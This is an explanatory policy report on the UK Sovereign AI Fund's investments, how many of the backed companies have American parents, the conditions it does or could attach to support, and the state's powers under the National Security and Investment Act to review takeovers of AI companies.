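| Company | Date | Round | Valuation | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | 20 July 2026 | $450m | – | Cambridge |
| OLIX | 30 July 2026 | – | At least $1bn | UK |
| Fractile | 11 November 2026 | Over £500m | Above £5bn | Bristol and London |
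| Potential Sciences | November 2026 | – | – | UK |
| Agon | November 2026 | – | – | – |

CuspAI, which Sovereign AI (2026) describes as founded and headquartered in Cambridge, raised its money in a Series B, usually a start-up's second large round. It has had substantial American backing. New Enterprise Associates (NEA), a large American venture firm, co-led its previous round with Temasek in 2025. Tech.eu's database also lists NEA among the investors that have shared a deal with the fund. The database doesn't link NEA to a particular company, but CuspAI is the natural guess.

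Sovereign AI (2026) called OLIX one of Britain's newest "unicorns", or private start-ups worth at least $1bn. The UK government issued a press release on 3 August, a few days after the deal became public. OLIX is the new company whose ownership most needs checking, because it already has a parent, Bletchley Industries. If that holding company is British and has no foreign company above it, OLIX is British too.

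Pat Gelsinger, the American former chief executive of Intel, invested in Fractile in early 2025, well before the state backed it. Judging by the published figures, investors in the November round bought only about a tenth of the company. Even if American funds had bought every new share, they would still have been far from a majority, and an existing British parent would have remained the parent.

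None of the five new companies has a known American parent. If none in fact has one, the US-owned share of all backed companies had fallen to 29% by early December.

The share is lower for equity alone. In July the fund held shares in three companies, and Isomorphic was the only one known to be US-owned. By December it was the only one known to be US-owned out of eight, or 13%. If Callosum turns out to be DSIT's fourth company, the US-owned share of the equity investments fell from two in three to one in four. "More than one in three" would be true of the equity investments only if at least three of the eight companies had American parents.

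The share of US-owned companies is higher among compute recipients. If the fourth company is one of them, half of the original six were US-owned. Adding Potential Sciences, which received both kinds of support, makes it three of seven, or 43%, provided that it has no American parent. Three of the four US-owned companies therefore probably used public supercomputers without giving the state any shares. The exception is Isomorphic, whose $2.1bn round is the largest the fund is known to have joined.

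## What the fund asks of companies in return

The fund's published rules do not exclude companies because of who owns them, so Isomorphic, Cosine and Odyssey did not break those rules by having American parents. Applicants must be registered in Britain or do AI work there, and the British subsidiary of an American group can meet either test.

### Who can apply

The table lists the eligibility requirements for four kinds of support, as Sovereign AI describes them on its website and in its grant rules.

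| Support | UK registration | Work in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Not listed as a test | "Substantive" AI research and development |
| Grants | The lead applicant only | The whole project |
| Procurement contracts | Required | The company must be building AI capabilities in the UK |
| Visa refunds | Open to "UK AI companies" | The job must be a UK research role |

For compute, the fund publishes no threshold for "substantive". Odyssey qualified while running operations in California, so a company evidently doesn't need to be centred in Britain. The fund then judged applicants on their relevance to British capability, growth prospects, research quality and computing needs. A company has to pass these tests when it applies, but DSIT's statement that it set no binding conditions suggests that the company doesn't have to keep passing them.

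The grant rules are stricter. Foreign organisations can join a project as partners, but the work must take place in Britain, and the recipient has to share what it builds. The fund can pay all the eligible costs if the creator won't exploit the dataset or laboratory commercially and access is broad and open. A company that expects to profit normally gets up to half its costs and must find the rest from private sources. It can get up to 70% if, among other things, others have an enforceable right to use the result. These conditions cover only the project, not the company's future. The opening round had only £9m in total, enough for one grant of the maximum size. The government hopes to spend up to £160m on such grants over four years.

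UK registration is an easy test to meet. Anyone can register a company online for a small fee, usually within a day or two, and its directors and shareholders can all live abroad. The International Trade Administration, the US Commerce Department's export promotion agency, advertised the grants to American firms. Its notice, *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, described them as open to UK-registered companies and to consortia that included non-UK ones. According to the notice, the British government views sovereign AI as "about leverage, not control" and acknowledges that no British set of AI technology could do without American companies. American firms were therefore not exploiting an oversight in the rules.

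The gap between the label and the rule is wider for procurement. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) presented the scheme as help for British start-ups, but the eligibility rule requires UK registration and work in the UK, not British ownership. The scheme is limited to start-ups and small and medium-sized businesses, which could exclude some American subsidiaries because of their parent companies' size. Definitions of a small business often include the staff and turnover of the whole corporate group. Under such a definition, Isomorphic would be far too large because it belongs to Alphabet, while Cosine might still qualify.

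### Equity on market terms

The fund buys shares on "market terms", according to Sovereign AI's strategy. Its website tells founders that its terms match those of any serious venture capital firm (Sovereign AI). Venture investors typically ask for regular financial information, the right to maintain their percentage stake by investing in later rounds, and priority in getting their money back if the company is sold for a low price. They rarely ask a company to stay in a particular country, because a move to the United States may make their shares more valuable. By promising market terms, the fund has therefore more or less promised not to set conditions on where companies are based.

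The fund's £10m limit is less certain than the strategy suggests. Boardwave (2026), a network for European software founders, gave the limit as £20m, as does the description that the fund's website supplies to search engines. If the fund can invest £20m, its largest possible share of Isomorphic's $2.1bn round doubles, but only to about 1.3%.

The fund chooses companies on technical merit, commercial potential and relevance to British priorities, its spokesperson Michael Gaffney said in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). The last criterion is broad enough for the investment committee to turn down a company over its ownership, but the committee evidently did not see Alphabet's control of Isomorphic as a reason to do so.

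The fund's shares belong to British Technology Investments Ltd, a company the government already owned, so that company would negotiate any conditions. The AI minister told Parliament in an answer of 22 May 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the government would judge the fund partly on how well it grew and anchored companies in the UK. The fund's managers are therefore accountable for keeping companies in Britain, but the fund's contracts do not oblige the companies to stay.

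Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* include whether a company needs a UK headquarters to receive investment, what happens if it moves abroad, and whether the fund attaches conditions to keep companies in the country. Other evidence largely answers these questions.

Odyssey's award shows that a company doesn't need a British headquarters to receive compute. The first three companies the fund bought shares in all work mainly in Britain, so those investments don't show whether it could also buy shares in a company with its head office in a city like San Francisco.

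In its answers on relocation and conditions, DSIT said it probably could not recover its support from a company that left the UK. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* states that the fund does not require the companies it invests in to remain in the UK and relies on incentives instead.

A minister defended this approach in the House of Lords on 1 June. When a peer asked what the fund or the government would do to keep growing companies headquartered in Britain, the minister mentioned public computing, government purchasing and "AI growth zones", areas meant to attract data centres, but no obligation on the companies. In the same exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces from the official parliamentary record, another peer asked whether the fund would refuse to support companies that trained models abroad on copyrighted work without a licence. The minister replied that companies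 must comply with applicable UK law, so the fund was declining to use its money to obtain more than the law already required.

### What a right of first refusal is worth

Some companies that received computing hours from the fund granted it rights of first refusal, the main thing it is known to have obtained in return. The UK government's launch announcement called these rights "investment options", which probably overstates their value. A financial option usually lets its holder buy shares at a price fixed in advance, whereas the holder of a right of first refusal normally pays the price of the new funding round.

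A right of first refusal can be worth much less to the fund than an option to buy shares at an earlier valuation. Suppose a company is worth £20m when it receives its computing hours. It uses them to train a good model, and a year later investors value it at £40m. With a right of first refusal, the fund would pay £2m for £2m of shares, a price its own supercomputers helped to raise. An option at the old valuation would let it buy the same shares for £1m, making the public £1m better off at once.

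Such a right is still worth having when a company is popular. Sought-after start-ups turn investors away, and with the right, the fund could join a round it would otherwise have missed.

It may also matter which company in a group signed. A group with an American parent normally raises money through the parent, because investors want shares in the parent. If Cosine is one of the five companies that granted rights, a promise by its British subsidiary alone would be of little use when the parent, Buildt Inc., sold new shares. The fund's lawyers presumably thought of this, and could have had the parent sign too. The same problem arises if a company flips after signing, unless the contract also binds the new parent.

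Even this mild right can deter other investors. A venture firm may spend weeks studying a company and negotiating a price, then lose the shares it wanted to the fund. Investors and founders therefore often try to limit a right of first refusal to part of the round. Boardwave expected some of the fund's equity deals to include such a right as well.

### How binding conditions work

A public investor can ask for much more. Suppose the fund puts £5m into Fenland, the invented Cambridge company, and wants its research to stay in Britain.

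The most direct method is a *research-location covenant*, a promise to do a certain amount of research in a certain place. Fenland might agree to keep at least 70% of its researchers in the UK for five years and report the numbers annually. That promise would be hard to enforce, because English courts rarely order a company to carry on a business against its will. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make Safeway keep a supermarket open in Sheffield, although its lease required it. If Fenland broke its promise, the fund would probably have to sue for damages, and it would struggle to put a figure on what Britain had lost if forty researchers moved to California.

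A *clawback* avoids that argument by fixing the payment in advance. The contract might require Fenland to repay £5m, perhaps with interest, if it moves its research abroad within five years. The courts will not enforce a sum out of all proportion to the interest it protects, but they have given businesses considerable freedom since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015. A requirement to repay the original support would be hard to challenge.

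Clawback suits grants and computing time better than shares. To get its money back from a shareholding, the fund would need someone to buy the shares. A British company can generally buy back its own shares only with accumulated profits, which most AI start-ups don't have, or with money raised by issuing new shares. Private companies can also use their capital, but the procedure is more cumbersome. The fund could make the founders personally liable, but few founders would agree to that.

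A flat repayment is also a weak deterrent for a successful company. The first six compute awards averaged £2.3m each. If an American group offered £500m for one of those companies, repaying an average award would take less than half a percent of the price.

*Limits on moving intellectual property* cover the company's patents, code and trained models. Fenland would have to ask the fund before transferring them abroad or granting a foreign company an exclusive licence, which can have almost the same effect. A useful clause also has to cover a sale of the company, because an American company that bought Fenland's shares would control the technology even though the British company still owned the patents. The clause can't stop researchers from leaving with what they know, which may be much of an AI company's advantage.

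A *golden share* is a single share that lets its owner veto certain decisions, however small the owner's financial stake. The British government has one in BAE Systems, the defence company. Without the government's consent, the company can't change its rules that limit any one foreign shareholder to 15% and require a British chief executive.

A golden share in Fenland would have to cover the group's parent company. If Fenland has already flipped, a veto over the sale of the British subsidiary won't stop anyone from buying its Delaware parent. The veto also works only if a minister is willing to use it. The government kept a golden share in the carmaker Jaguar when it privatised the company in 1984, but waived its protection in 1989, before it was due to expire, so that Ford could buy the company.

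### What other public funds require

In *State capital meets supercomputing*, a note on the fund's launch, the law firm Bristows observed that other national investment funds often seek commitments to keep research in their own country. The firm found Sovereign AI's terms unclear at that point. Other public programmes in Britain and abroad have tried several versions of such commitments.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British body that funds high-risk science. It has gone further than the fund by paying American companies directly. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA awarded the £52m, 13% of the £400m it had allocated in two years, to nine firms based in the United States and three American-headquartered firms that had set up British arms shortly before their awards. The venture firm Pillar VC received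 £10.9m a day after registering a British subsidiary, so a registration test can establish little. Normal Computing, an AI company with an American parent, set up its British arm three weeks before its £6m agreement began.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how paying American venture and technology firms met ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding went to UK-based teams. It said it funded foreign organisations to bring scientific capabilities to Britain, with "contractual protections" to ensure that the UK benefited.

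The protections seem to have had some effect. Normal Computing told Amin and Wichers that its contract required it to build British operations, and that it had reinvested about 150% of the award in the UK. Motif Neurotech, which makes brain-stimulation devices, now has a British subsidiary with engineers in London. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but outsiders can check whether a company has opened an office and hired engineers. However, requiring a company to operate in the UK doesn't protect the public if the company fails. ARIA awarded almost £9m to Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and later closed one of its two contracts with the company. Amin and Wichers found it unclear whether Rain was still trading.

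ARIA normally takes no shares and no rights to inventions. It reportedly charges a royalty on intellectual property that companies commercialise outside the UK, though how this works in practice is unclear. Unlike a ban, a royalty lets the company take its technology abroad while giving the public some of the income. ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so nobody could use an ordinary FOI request to learn about its contract terms, the way The New Contract did with the fund's.

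In May 2020, the British government's Future Fund began lending between £125,000 and £5m to start-ups that could find matching private money. The loans could later turn into shares. An applicant had to be a UK company and, if it belonged to a group, the group's ultimate parent. The Citizens later used the same test to count the Sovereign AI Fund's American companies. Isomorphic, Cosine and Odyssey would all have failed it.

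The rule lasted about six weeks in its original form. At the end of June 2020 the government exempted companies that had acquired a foreign parent because an accelerator such as Y Combinator required one. It had found that the parent test excluded start-ups it regarded as British in every way that mattered. It still required at least half of a company's staff to be in the UK or at least half of its revenue to come from British sales. The Future Fund also had some financial protection, because the government could receive at least twice what it had lent if a company sold itself before the loan had turned into shares.

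The European Innovation Council Fund, the EU's venture fund, buys minority stakes in start-ups based in the EU and some associated countries. Britain rejoined the EU's research programme in 2024 but stayed out of the fund, so British companies could apply for the council's grants but not for equity investment. The fund's guidelines allow it to seek a blocking minority where Europe might otherwise lose an important technology. A blocking minority is a stake large enough to stop major decisions that need more than a simple majority.

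A blocking stake, usually just over 25%, is expensive. The Sovereign AI Fund usually invests no more than £10m, so it could buy one only in a company worth less than £40m after the investment. A quarter of Fractile, at its November valuation of more than £5bn, would have cost over £1.25bn, more than twice the fund's original budget.

The Israel Innovation Authority, which mainly gives grants, has long required the companies it supports to do research locally. They must ask permission before transferring the resulting know-how abroad, and they normally have to pay. The payment depends broadly on the price of the technology and the share of the research the state financed, up to a limit of six times the grants plus interest. The limit falls to three times if the company keeps at least three quarters of its research jobs in Israel for three years.

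Suppose the authority gave a company $2m of the $10m it spent on research, and a foreign buyer pays $100m for the technology. The state funded 20% of the research, so the payment would be $20m. The limit reduces it to $12m before interest, or to $6m if the researchers stay. The payment is large enough to affect negotiations over a sale, and the lower limit rewards the buyer for keeping the laboratory open.

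Israel used to forbid such transfers almost completely. In 2005 it began allowing them in return for payments, partly because the restrictions had made companies that accepted grants less attractive to foreign buyers. This supports the view that strict bans put off investors. But Israel's start-up industry became one of the most successful in the world with the payments in place, so charging for transfers is evidently compatible with a lot of foreign investment.

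### Should the fund impose conditions?

The argument for conditions is that the fund exists to keep companies in Britain, but its incentives are strongest at the beginning. A start-up that needs chips and visas this year may have plenty of both by the time an American buyer appears. CMS, an international law firm, warned that founders would gladly take government support, and might even grow in the UK, before moving to the US.

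CMS cited as evidence the share listings that the London Stock Exchange had lost to the United States. This shows that successful companies go to America for money, but a company can list abroad without moving its work. Arm, for example, listed in New York in 2023 and kept its headquarters in Cambridge. For a fund concerned mainly with research, a condition on the laboratory's location would make more sense than one on where the shares trade.

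The fund points to its incentives, which are substantial. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) promised a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity by 2030 and £250m of credits for commercial cloud services. As early evidence that such support works, it cited an Innovate UK programme in which £100m of public grants had "leveraged" over £1.25bn of private money. Some of that money would probably have come anyway. The programme is also evidence only that supported companies can raise capital, which doesn't address the worry that they will leave once they have raised it.

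Travers Smith thought incentives were probably the right approach because mandates rarely produce the best companies. It offered no data for this, but the reasoning is plausible. The founders the fund most wants can choose between many investors. If the fund requires a five-year promise about where to hire and another investor doesn't, the strongest founders may choose the other investor, leaving the fund with companies that had no better offer. The Future Fund's quick retreat is the best British evidence that ownership rules exclude companies the government would like to help, though it concerned who could apply rather than what companies had to promise.

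Later investors have their own reason to object to a veto. Suppose an American company would pay £400m for Fenland, and the best bidder willing to keep it in Britain would pay £250m. Blocking the American sale costs the shareholders £150m. If the fund owns 2%, it loses £3m, and the founders and private investors lose the other £147m. Later investors can foresee this loss, so they will offer less for their shares or ask the fund to drop the veto. Bristows raised the same concern at the launch, when it wondered how other investors would react to whatever terms the fund sought.

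How much a promise to stay in the UK matters depends on whether founders want to leave. Calum Chace, co-founder of the AI company Conscium, said that uncertainty under President Trump was making it more attractive for entrepreneurs to stay, according to UKTN's *UK's Sovereign AI fund is needed to avoid Trump era mayhem* (2026). If many founders agree, the promise would be easy for them to make but would achieve less, since most would have stayed anyway. This is one founder's impression, though, and a condition written for five or ten years has to work beyond a single presidential term.

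The strongest objections concern equity. Isomorphic raised $2.1bn and could easily have replaced the fund's contribution, so the fund had too little bargaining power to demand a golden share. It has more in small first rounds, where £5m can be most of the money, but there it promised founders the same terms as other investors offer.

The fund could more easily attach conditions to computing time. By June, applicants had asked for about 22 times as many hours as the first six recipients got, so the fund could have lost many of them and still allocated every hour. Losing the best applicants would have been a concern, but few private investors can offer free time on a national supercomputer. The award is also a gift, which makes it easier to justify asking for something back. A modest condition, such as repaying the value of the hours if the company moved its research abroad within three years,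 would not stop a valuable company from leaving, but the public would recover its costs. Requiring an Israeli-style multiple of that value would recover more and might affect the company's decision to leave. Since three of the four US-owned companies probably received compute and not equity, a repayment condition would also have covered most of the cases that Darling complained about.

### The first procurement contracts

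The fund's first two procurement contracts, which the Cabinet Office announced on 2 December 2026, came with a clearer statement about location than its equity and compute deals. Both winners will do all their project development in the UK, though the announcement doesn't make clear whether the contracts require this or the companies simply plan to do it. The winners keep the intellectual property they create.

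Arondite received £3.1m to extend Cobalt, its software for running military operations, so that the armed forces can swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword received £2m to give government departments access to open-weight models hosted on computers in Britain. Anyone can download and run such models. Doubleword has 18 months and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Its chief executive calls the result "His Majesty's Token Service", after tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

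The two contracts total £5.1m, under 3% of the scheme's £180m. The government gets working software, so it benefits even if a supplier later leaves. Under the arrangement that Boardwave described in April, the government also has the right to use what the companies develop. But that right wouldn't give it a say over who buys a company, and the intellectual property would pass to the new owner with the company. Doubleword's ultimate parent has not been publicly established, and the scheme's rules did not require it to be British.

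The promise to work in the UK also covers only the projects. Arondite has tripled its staff to 80 this year and expects to employ about 150 people by the summer of 2027. It also plans to open its first foreign office, in Oslo, and invest £35m there over five years, more than eleven times the value of its contract. This is ordinary growth for a defence company with customers abroad, so a condition covering the whole company would have to distinguish it from the departures the fund wants to prevent.

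## What the state can do if a company moves or is sold

Ministers can block the sale of a British AI company, or attach conditions to it, if the sale endangers national security. They have no general power to stop the same company from hiring its next hundred researchers in California. Darling's word in the New Statesman, "helpless", is therefore too strong for takeovers but close to accurate for relocation. The fund's shares add little to ministers' powers, because its stakes are probably too small to block a sale or a move.

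### What counts as taking control

The power over sales comes from the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022. It lets a minister examine deals in which someone gains control of a company, or of an asset such as source code, an algorithm or a trade secret. The Act sets no minimum deal size, so a start-up with ten employees can be covered. The Cabinet Office runs the system. Louise Haigh became the minister in charge on 20 July 2026, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

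A buyer gains control of a company when its share of the equity or the votes rises above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more. Each threshold counts separately, so a shareholder that goes from 40% to 60% legally gains control again. A buyer also gains control if its votes let it pass or block any class of shareholder resolution. The weakest form of control is "material influence" over the company's policy, which an investor can have with well under 25%, for example if it also appoints directors.

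The percentages apply to each buyer, not to foreign investors as a group. Marsh, the invented company that sold 12% of its shares to each of five American funds, became 60% American-held without any fund reaching 25%. The government could have reviewed the sales only if the funds had agreed to act together or one of them had material influence.

### Which AI companies are on the list

A buyer must notify the government before it crosses one of the share or voting thresholds in a company that does certain listed work in the UK. AI is one of the 17 listed areas, but under *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* regulations, AI research and products count only if they are for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

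Ineffable Intelligence's research into AI that learns from experience doesn't obviously fit any of those purposes. Some of the fund's other companies may fall under different areas in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on notifiable acquisitions*. Fractile and OLIX design chips, so they probably count as computing hardware companies. Twig Bio's engineered microbes look like synthetic biology, Agon's battlefield simulations could count as defence or military work, and CuspAI may fall under advanced materials. Whether each company is covered depends on long technical definitions and on exactly what it makes.

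Buyers don't have to notify the government if they gain only material influence or buy only assets. The government can still examine those deals, and the parties can notify it voluntarily to find out whether it will.

Ministers plan to change the list for the first time since 2022. In 2025 they consulted on removing companies that merely use off-the-shelf AI and adding those that create AI or improve its capabilities. In March 2026, the UK government said in its response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026), that the revised category would cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, and that chips would get their own category.

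Macfarlanes' *What's Caught And What's Not?* (2026) called this a narrowing of the AI category. The change does narrow the category for banks and retailers that license a chatbot, but it may well widen it for the companies in the fund's portfolio, because a laboratory that builds general AI systems could fall under it without having one of the three current purposes. As of late September, the change still needed secondary legislation. The Act's thresholds for control were unchanged as of August.

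### From notification to final order

Suppose an American group offers to buy all of Fenland, the invented Cambridge company, which now makes software for tracking drones. Tracking objects is on the list, so the buyer has to notify the government and wait.

Officials first check that the notice is complete. This took a median of 11 working days for compulsory notifications in the year to March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Fifth NSI Act Annual Report* (2026). The government then has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. To call it in, the minister needs only a reasonable suspicion that the deal may create a risk to national security.

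The assessment lasts up to 30 working days. The minister can extend it by 45 more, or longer if the buyer agrees. The assessment also pauses while the government waits for information it has formally demanded. Without agreed extensions or pauses, the three statutory periods total 105 working days, or about five months. During the assessment, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from acting too early, for instance by sending Fenland's source code to the buyer.

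At the end of the review, the minister either clears the deal or makes a final order. To make an order, the minister must be satisfied that a risk to national security is more likely than not, and must reasonably consider the measures necessary and proportionate. Under the Act, an order can require people "to do, or not to do, particular things", so the minister can forbid a sale, reverse one that has already happened, or allow it with conditions.

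National Law Review reports that conditions have typically included keeping capabilities and supply in the UK, protecting information, and restricting transfers of intellectual property or data. The fund left similar conditions out of its contracts. The state can therefore impose them on a company later, whether or not it has invested in that company, but only when control changes and only to deal with a security risk.

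If the buyer completes a listed deal without approval, the deal is void and the buyer may have committed an offence. Penalties can reach £10m or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. As of July 2026, the government had never imposed one. White & Case reported that in the year to March the government found 43 listed deals completed without approval and accepted assurances that the buyers would not do it again. For deals outside the list, the government can normally step in up to five years after completion, but it must act within six months of learning about the deal.

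### American parents and moves within a group

The government can still intervene when a company has an American parent. The Act covers a foreign company if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. Someone who buys a Delaware parent can also gain indirect control of its British subsidiary. So the sale of Buildt Inc., apparently Cosine's parent, could require approval even if the sellers and the buyer were all American and the British company's shares weren't sold.

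The minister's harder task in such a case would be explaining why the new owner threatened national security. That would be difficult if one American owner sold to another, unless the particular buyer was a concern. The purchase also has to be new, so the government cannot now call in Alphabet's long-standing control of Isomorphic Labs.

Orders can govern conduct outside the UK only by British nationals, UK residents, British companies or others who do business in the UK. An order could bind Fenland Ltd in Cambridge whoever owned it, but it could cover its parent's conduct in California only if the parent did business in the UK.

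A flip can also require approval. In Fenland's flip, the Delaware corporation gained control in the legal sense, even though the shareholders had not changed. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) confirmed plans to exempt internal reorganisations from compulsory notification. It is unclear whether the exemption will cover flips, because a flip puts a foreign parent at the top, while an ordinary internal reorganisation leaves the same ultimate parent in place. If it does, the government will no longer be notified automatically when a sensitive company is acquiring an American parent, though it could presumably still call the deal in.

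### How often the government intervenes

Ministers rarely use their strongest powers. The table's figures for blocked deals come from *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary by Dan Spacie for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The other figures come from Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions*. Each year runs from April to March.

| Year | Notifications reviewed | Deals called in | Abandoned after call-in | Final orders | Of which blocked the deal |
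|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 766 | 65 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| 2023–24 | 847 | 41 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 1,079 | 56 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| 2025–26 | 1,220 | 60 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The government blocked seven deals in four years. That somewhat understates its influence, because the parties abandoned another 30 deals after a call-in. Some of them probably expected a refusal, and other buyers may never have made an offer for the same reason.

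American buyers get about average scrutiny. They accounted for 28% of accepted notifications in 2025–26 and 23% of call-ins, according to Mondaq's *Insights From The Latest UK National Security And Investment Act Report*. They had roughly 14 call-ins against some 360 notifications, or about 4%. Chinese buyers accounted for 2% of notifications and 30% of call-ins, so the government probably called in more than half of their deals. British buyers accounted for 52% of call-ins. The shares overlap because a deal can have several buyers and a buyer can have links to several countries.

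Five of the nine final orders that year involved British buyers, and three involved Chinese buyers. The nine orders also involved American and German buyers. The government blocked only one deal, which would have transferred assets from Versarien, a British company that makes graphene, an extremely thin and strong form of carbon, to a Chinese-backed venture.

All seven blocked buyers had Chinese or Russian links. Trachet, in *How geopolitics is influencing investment*, described the same pattern in most of the publicly disclosed blocks. The government could legally stop a large American technology company from buying one of the fund's companies, but it had not blocked any such buyer under the Act in those four years.

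### British technology and its foreign buyers

The government has imposed conditions on American buyers. In 2025 QDI, a Californian maker of scientific instruments, bought Oxford NanoScience, which makes ultra-cold equipment for quantum research. According to RUSI, the government allowed the sale on condition that the business kept manufacturing in the UK and supplying customers from there. This is the best counterexample to Darling's claim, since the state used a foreign takeover to keep work in Britain. However, a factory's output is easier to define and inspect than AI research.

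The government can treat foreign buyers differently, as it did with Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, took full control of the factory in 2021. In November 2022, more than a year after the purchase, ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of it. The American chipmaker Vishay then agreed to buy the factory for $177m, and the government cleared that sale in 2024.

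Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips, is a closer match for the fund's companies. SoftBank of Japan bought it in 2024, and no final order followed. Officials may still have reviewed the deal, because the government has no duty to publish anything about a deal unless it makes a final order. But the government apparently saw no security reason to keep one of Britain's best-known AI chip companies in British hands.

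Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm shows that American buyers can meet serious resistance. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, agreed in 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40bn. Ministers intervened on national security grounds under an older merger law and ordered an in-depth investigation. Nvidia gave up in February 2022, but American regulators had also sued to stop the deal, so British pressure was at most part of the reason.

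### The limits of national security

Under official policy since 2024, the government uses the call-in power only to safeguard national security (Cabinet Office). Lost jobs, lower tax receipts or disappointment at losing another promising company are not grounds for blocking a sale.

The boundary is less clear than that policy suggests. RUSI found that the government's concerns in past cases went well beyond traditional security and included losing assured access to important technology. A minister might argue that Britain's armed forces depend on Cosine's coding agents, or that Fractile's chips matter to its military computing. It would be much harder to make that argument about a company that sells simulated worlds to film studios. Burnham's government has talked more about British control of technology than its predecessor did, and Spacie's commentary concluded that the government's decisions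 would be hard to predict.

The competition regulator can also stop a merger, but it looks at the effect on competition, not at where the company's laboratory will be. It cleared all 36 mergers it reviewed in 2025, according to Trachet.

### Leaving without a sale

A company can move most of its activity abroad without anyone gaining control of it. Suppose Fenland has 60 researchers in Cambridge and opens an office in San Francisco. It hires all its new staff there for three years, doesn't replace people who leave the Cambridge office, and starts its next model in California. No shares change hands, so the government would have no takeover to review, even though almost all of Fenland's research would have left Britain.

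If Fenland sold or licensed its existing code to an American company, the government could treat that as the acquisition of an asset. In 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Even a transfer between two companies in the same group can count if it gives one of them new rights to use the code. But code that Fenland's researchers haven't written yet doesn't count as an asset.

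Export controls could also delay a defence company's move abroad. Companies need a licence to send certain military technology, and civilian technology with military uses, out of the country, even by email. Most ordinary AI software is probably not covered.

Tax can make a move expensive. If a British company transfers its patents or code to a foreign affiliate, the tax authority normally treats the transfer as a sale at market value. A start-up that moves before its technology is worth much may owe little or nothing. These tax rules also don't stop people from taking jobs elsewhere.

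### What a small shareholder can do

The fund has rights as a shareholder, in addition to the state's powers. How much those rights let it do depends mainly on the size of its stake and on contracts that the government hasn't published. British company law gives only a rough idea of the fund's rights, and the contracts may add to them.

Shareholders decide ordinary matters by a simple majority of votes. Major changes, such as rewriting the company's constitution, need 75%, so a shareholder with more than 25% can block them. A shareholder with 5% can require the directors to call a meeting. The fund probably owns less than 1% of each of the largest companies it has invested in, so it can vote and receive the annual accounts but do little else.

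*Information rights* in an investment contract can improve on this. They typically provide regular management accounts and an annual budget, though companies often reserve them for shareholders with stakes above a certain size. They might give the fund early warning of a sale or a plan to expand abroad, but they would not give it a veto.

*Pre-emption rights*, which let shareholders keep their percentage stake by investing in later funding rounds, become more expensive to use as a company grows. A second version lets shareholders buy shares that another shareholder wants to sell. The fund's £10m limit would stop it from using this version to outbid a technology giant.

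*Drag-along clauses* matter most in a takeover. They let a specified majority of shareholders force the rest to sell to the same buyer, usually on the same terms. Venture investors want them because a buyer normally wants the whole company, and one small shareholder could otherwise hold up the sale to demand a better price. The fund promised founders market terms, so it has probably accepted such clauses.

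The fund could negotiate its own veto, but a normal venture contract often gives vetoes to the investors in a funding round as a group. If the fund supplied £10m of a £300m round, the other investors could outvote it. The fund could also ask a court to protect it from unfair treatment, but a court is unlikely to help a shareholder that receives the same price as everyone else and objects only because the buyer is American.

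### A hypothetical stake in CuspAI

The fund hasn't disclosed what it paid for its shares in CuspAI, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose it invested £10m, or about $13.5m, and the round valued CuspAI at $2.6bn including the new money. The fund would own 0.52% of the company. Suppose an American technology group then buys CuspAI for $7.8bn, three times that valuation.

If CuspAI had issued no more shares, the fund would receive about $40.5m, or £30m at the same exchange rate. Its profit of £20m would equal 4% of the original £500m budget. But a company growing this quickly would probably raise more money first. The table adds a later round in which CuspAI raises $1bn by selling new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company.

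| | Total invested | Stake at sale | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later round | £10m | 0.52% | £30m | £20m |
| Later round, fund doesn't take part | £10m | 0.42% | £24m | £14m |
| Later round, fund keeps its percentage | £13.8m | 0.52% | £30m | £16.2m |

The figures ignore fees, tax and any special rights attached to particular share classes. If the buyer paid with its own shares instead of cash, the British state would own a tiny part of an American technology group until it sold those shares.

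Suppose the drag-along clause took effect once holders of 75% of the shares had accepted an offer. To stop the sale, the fund would need other shareholders with more than 24% of the shares to join it. Otherwise it would have to sell its own shares, even if it objected on principle. It couldn't insist on a lower bid from a British buyer or make the new owner keep the laboratory in Cambridge.

The government could still review the purchase if CuspAI's work raised a security concern. The state's shares would be worth most if ministers approved the sale, but its security interests might favour blocking it. The £20m profit is too small to be a good reason to approve the sale.

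If a company that had received only computing time were sold, it would not owe the public any of the sale price. A right of first refusal would not help if the sale came before the company's next funding round. If the fund had instead invested £2.3m, the average value of the first six awards, in shares that tripled in value, it would have received £6.9m from the sale.

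## Whether US ownership matters for sovereignty

British AI companies usually rely on American models, chips, cloud services and investors even without an American parent, so having one adds less to their dependence on the United States than Darling's article implies. The parent matters much more when it is a working business such as Alphabet, which can decide where a laboratory's technology and profits go, than when it is a Delaware shell whose owners live in London.

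How worrying either case is depends on what sovereignty means. Ministers, MPs and campaigners use the word differently, and only some of them mean British ownership.

### Leverage without ownership

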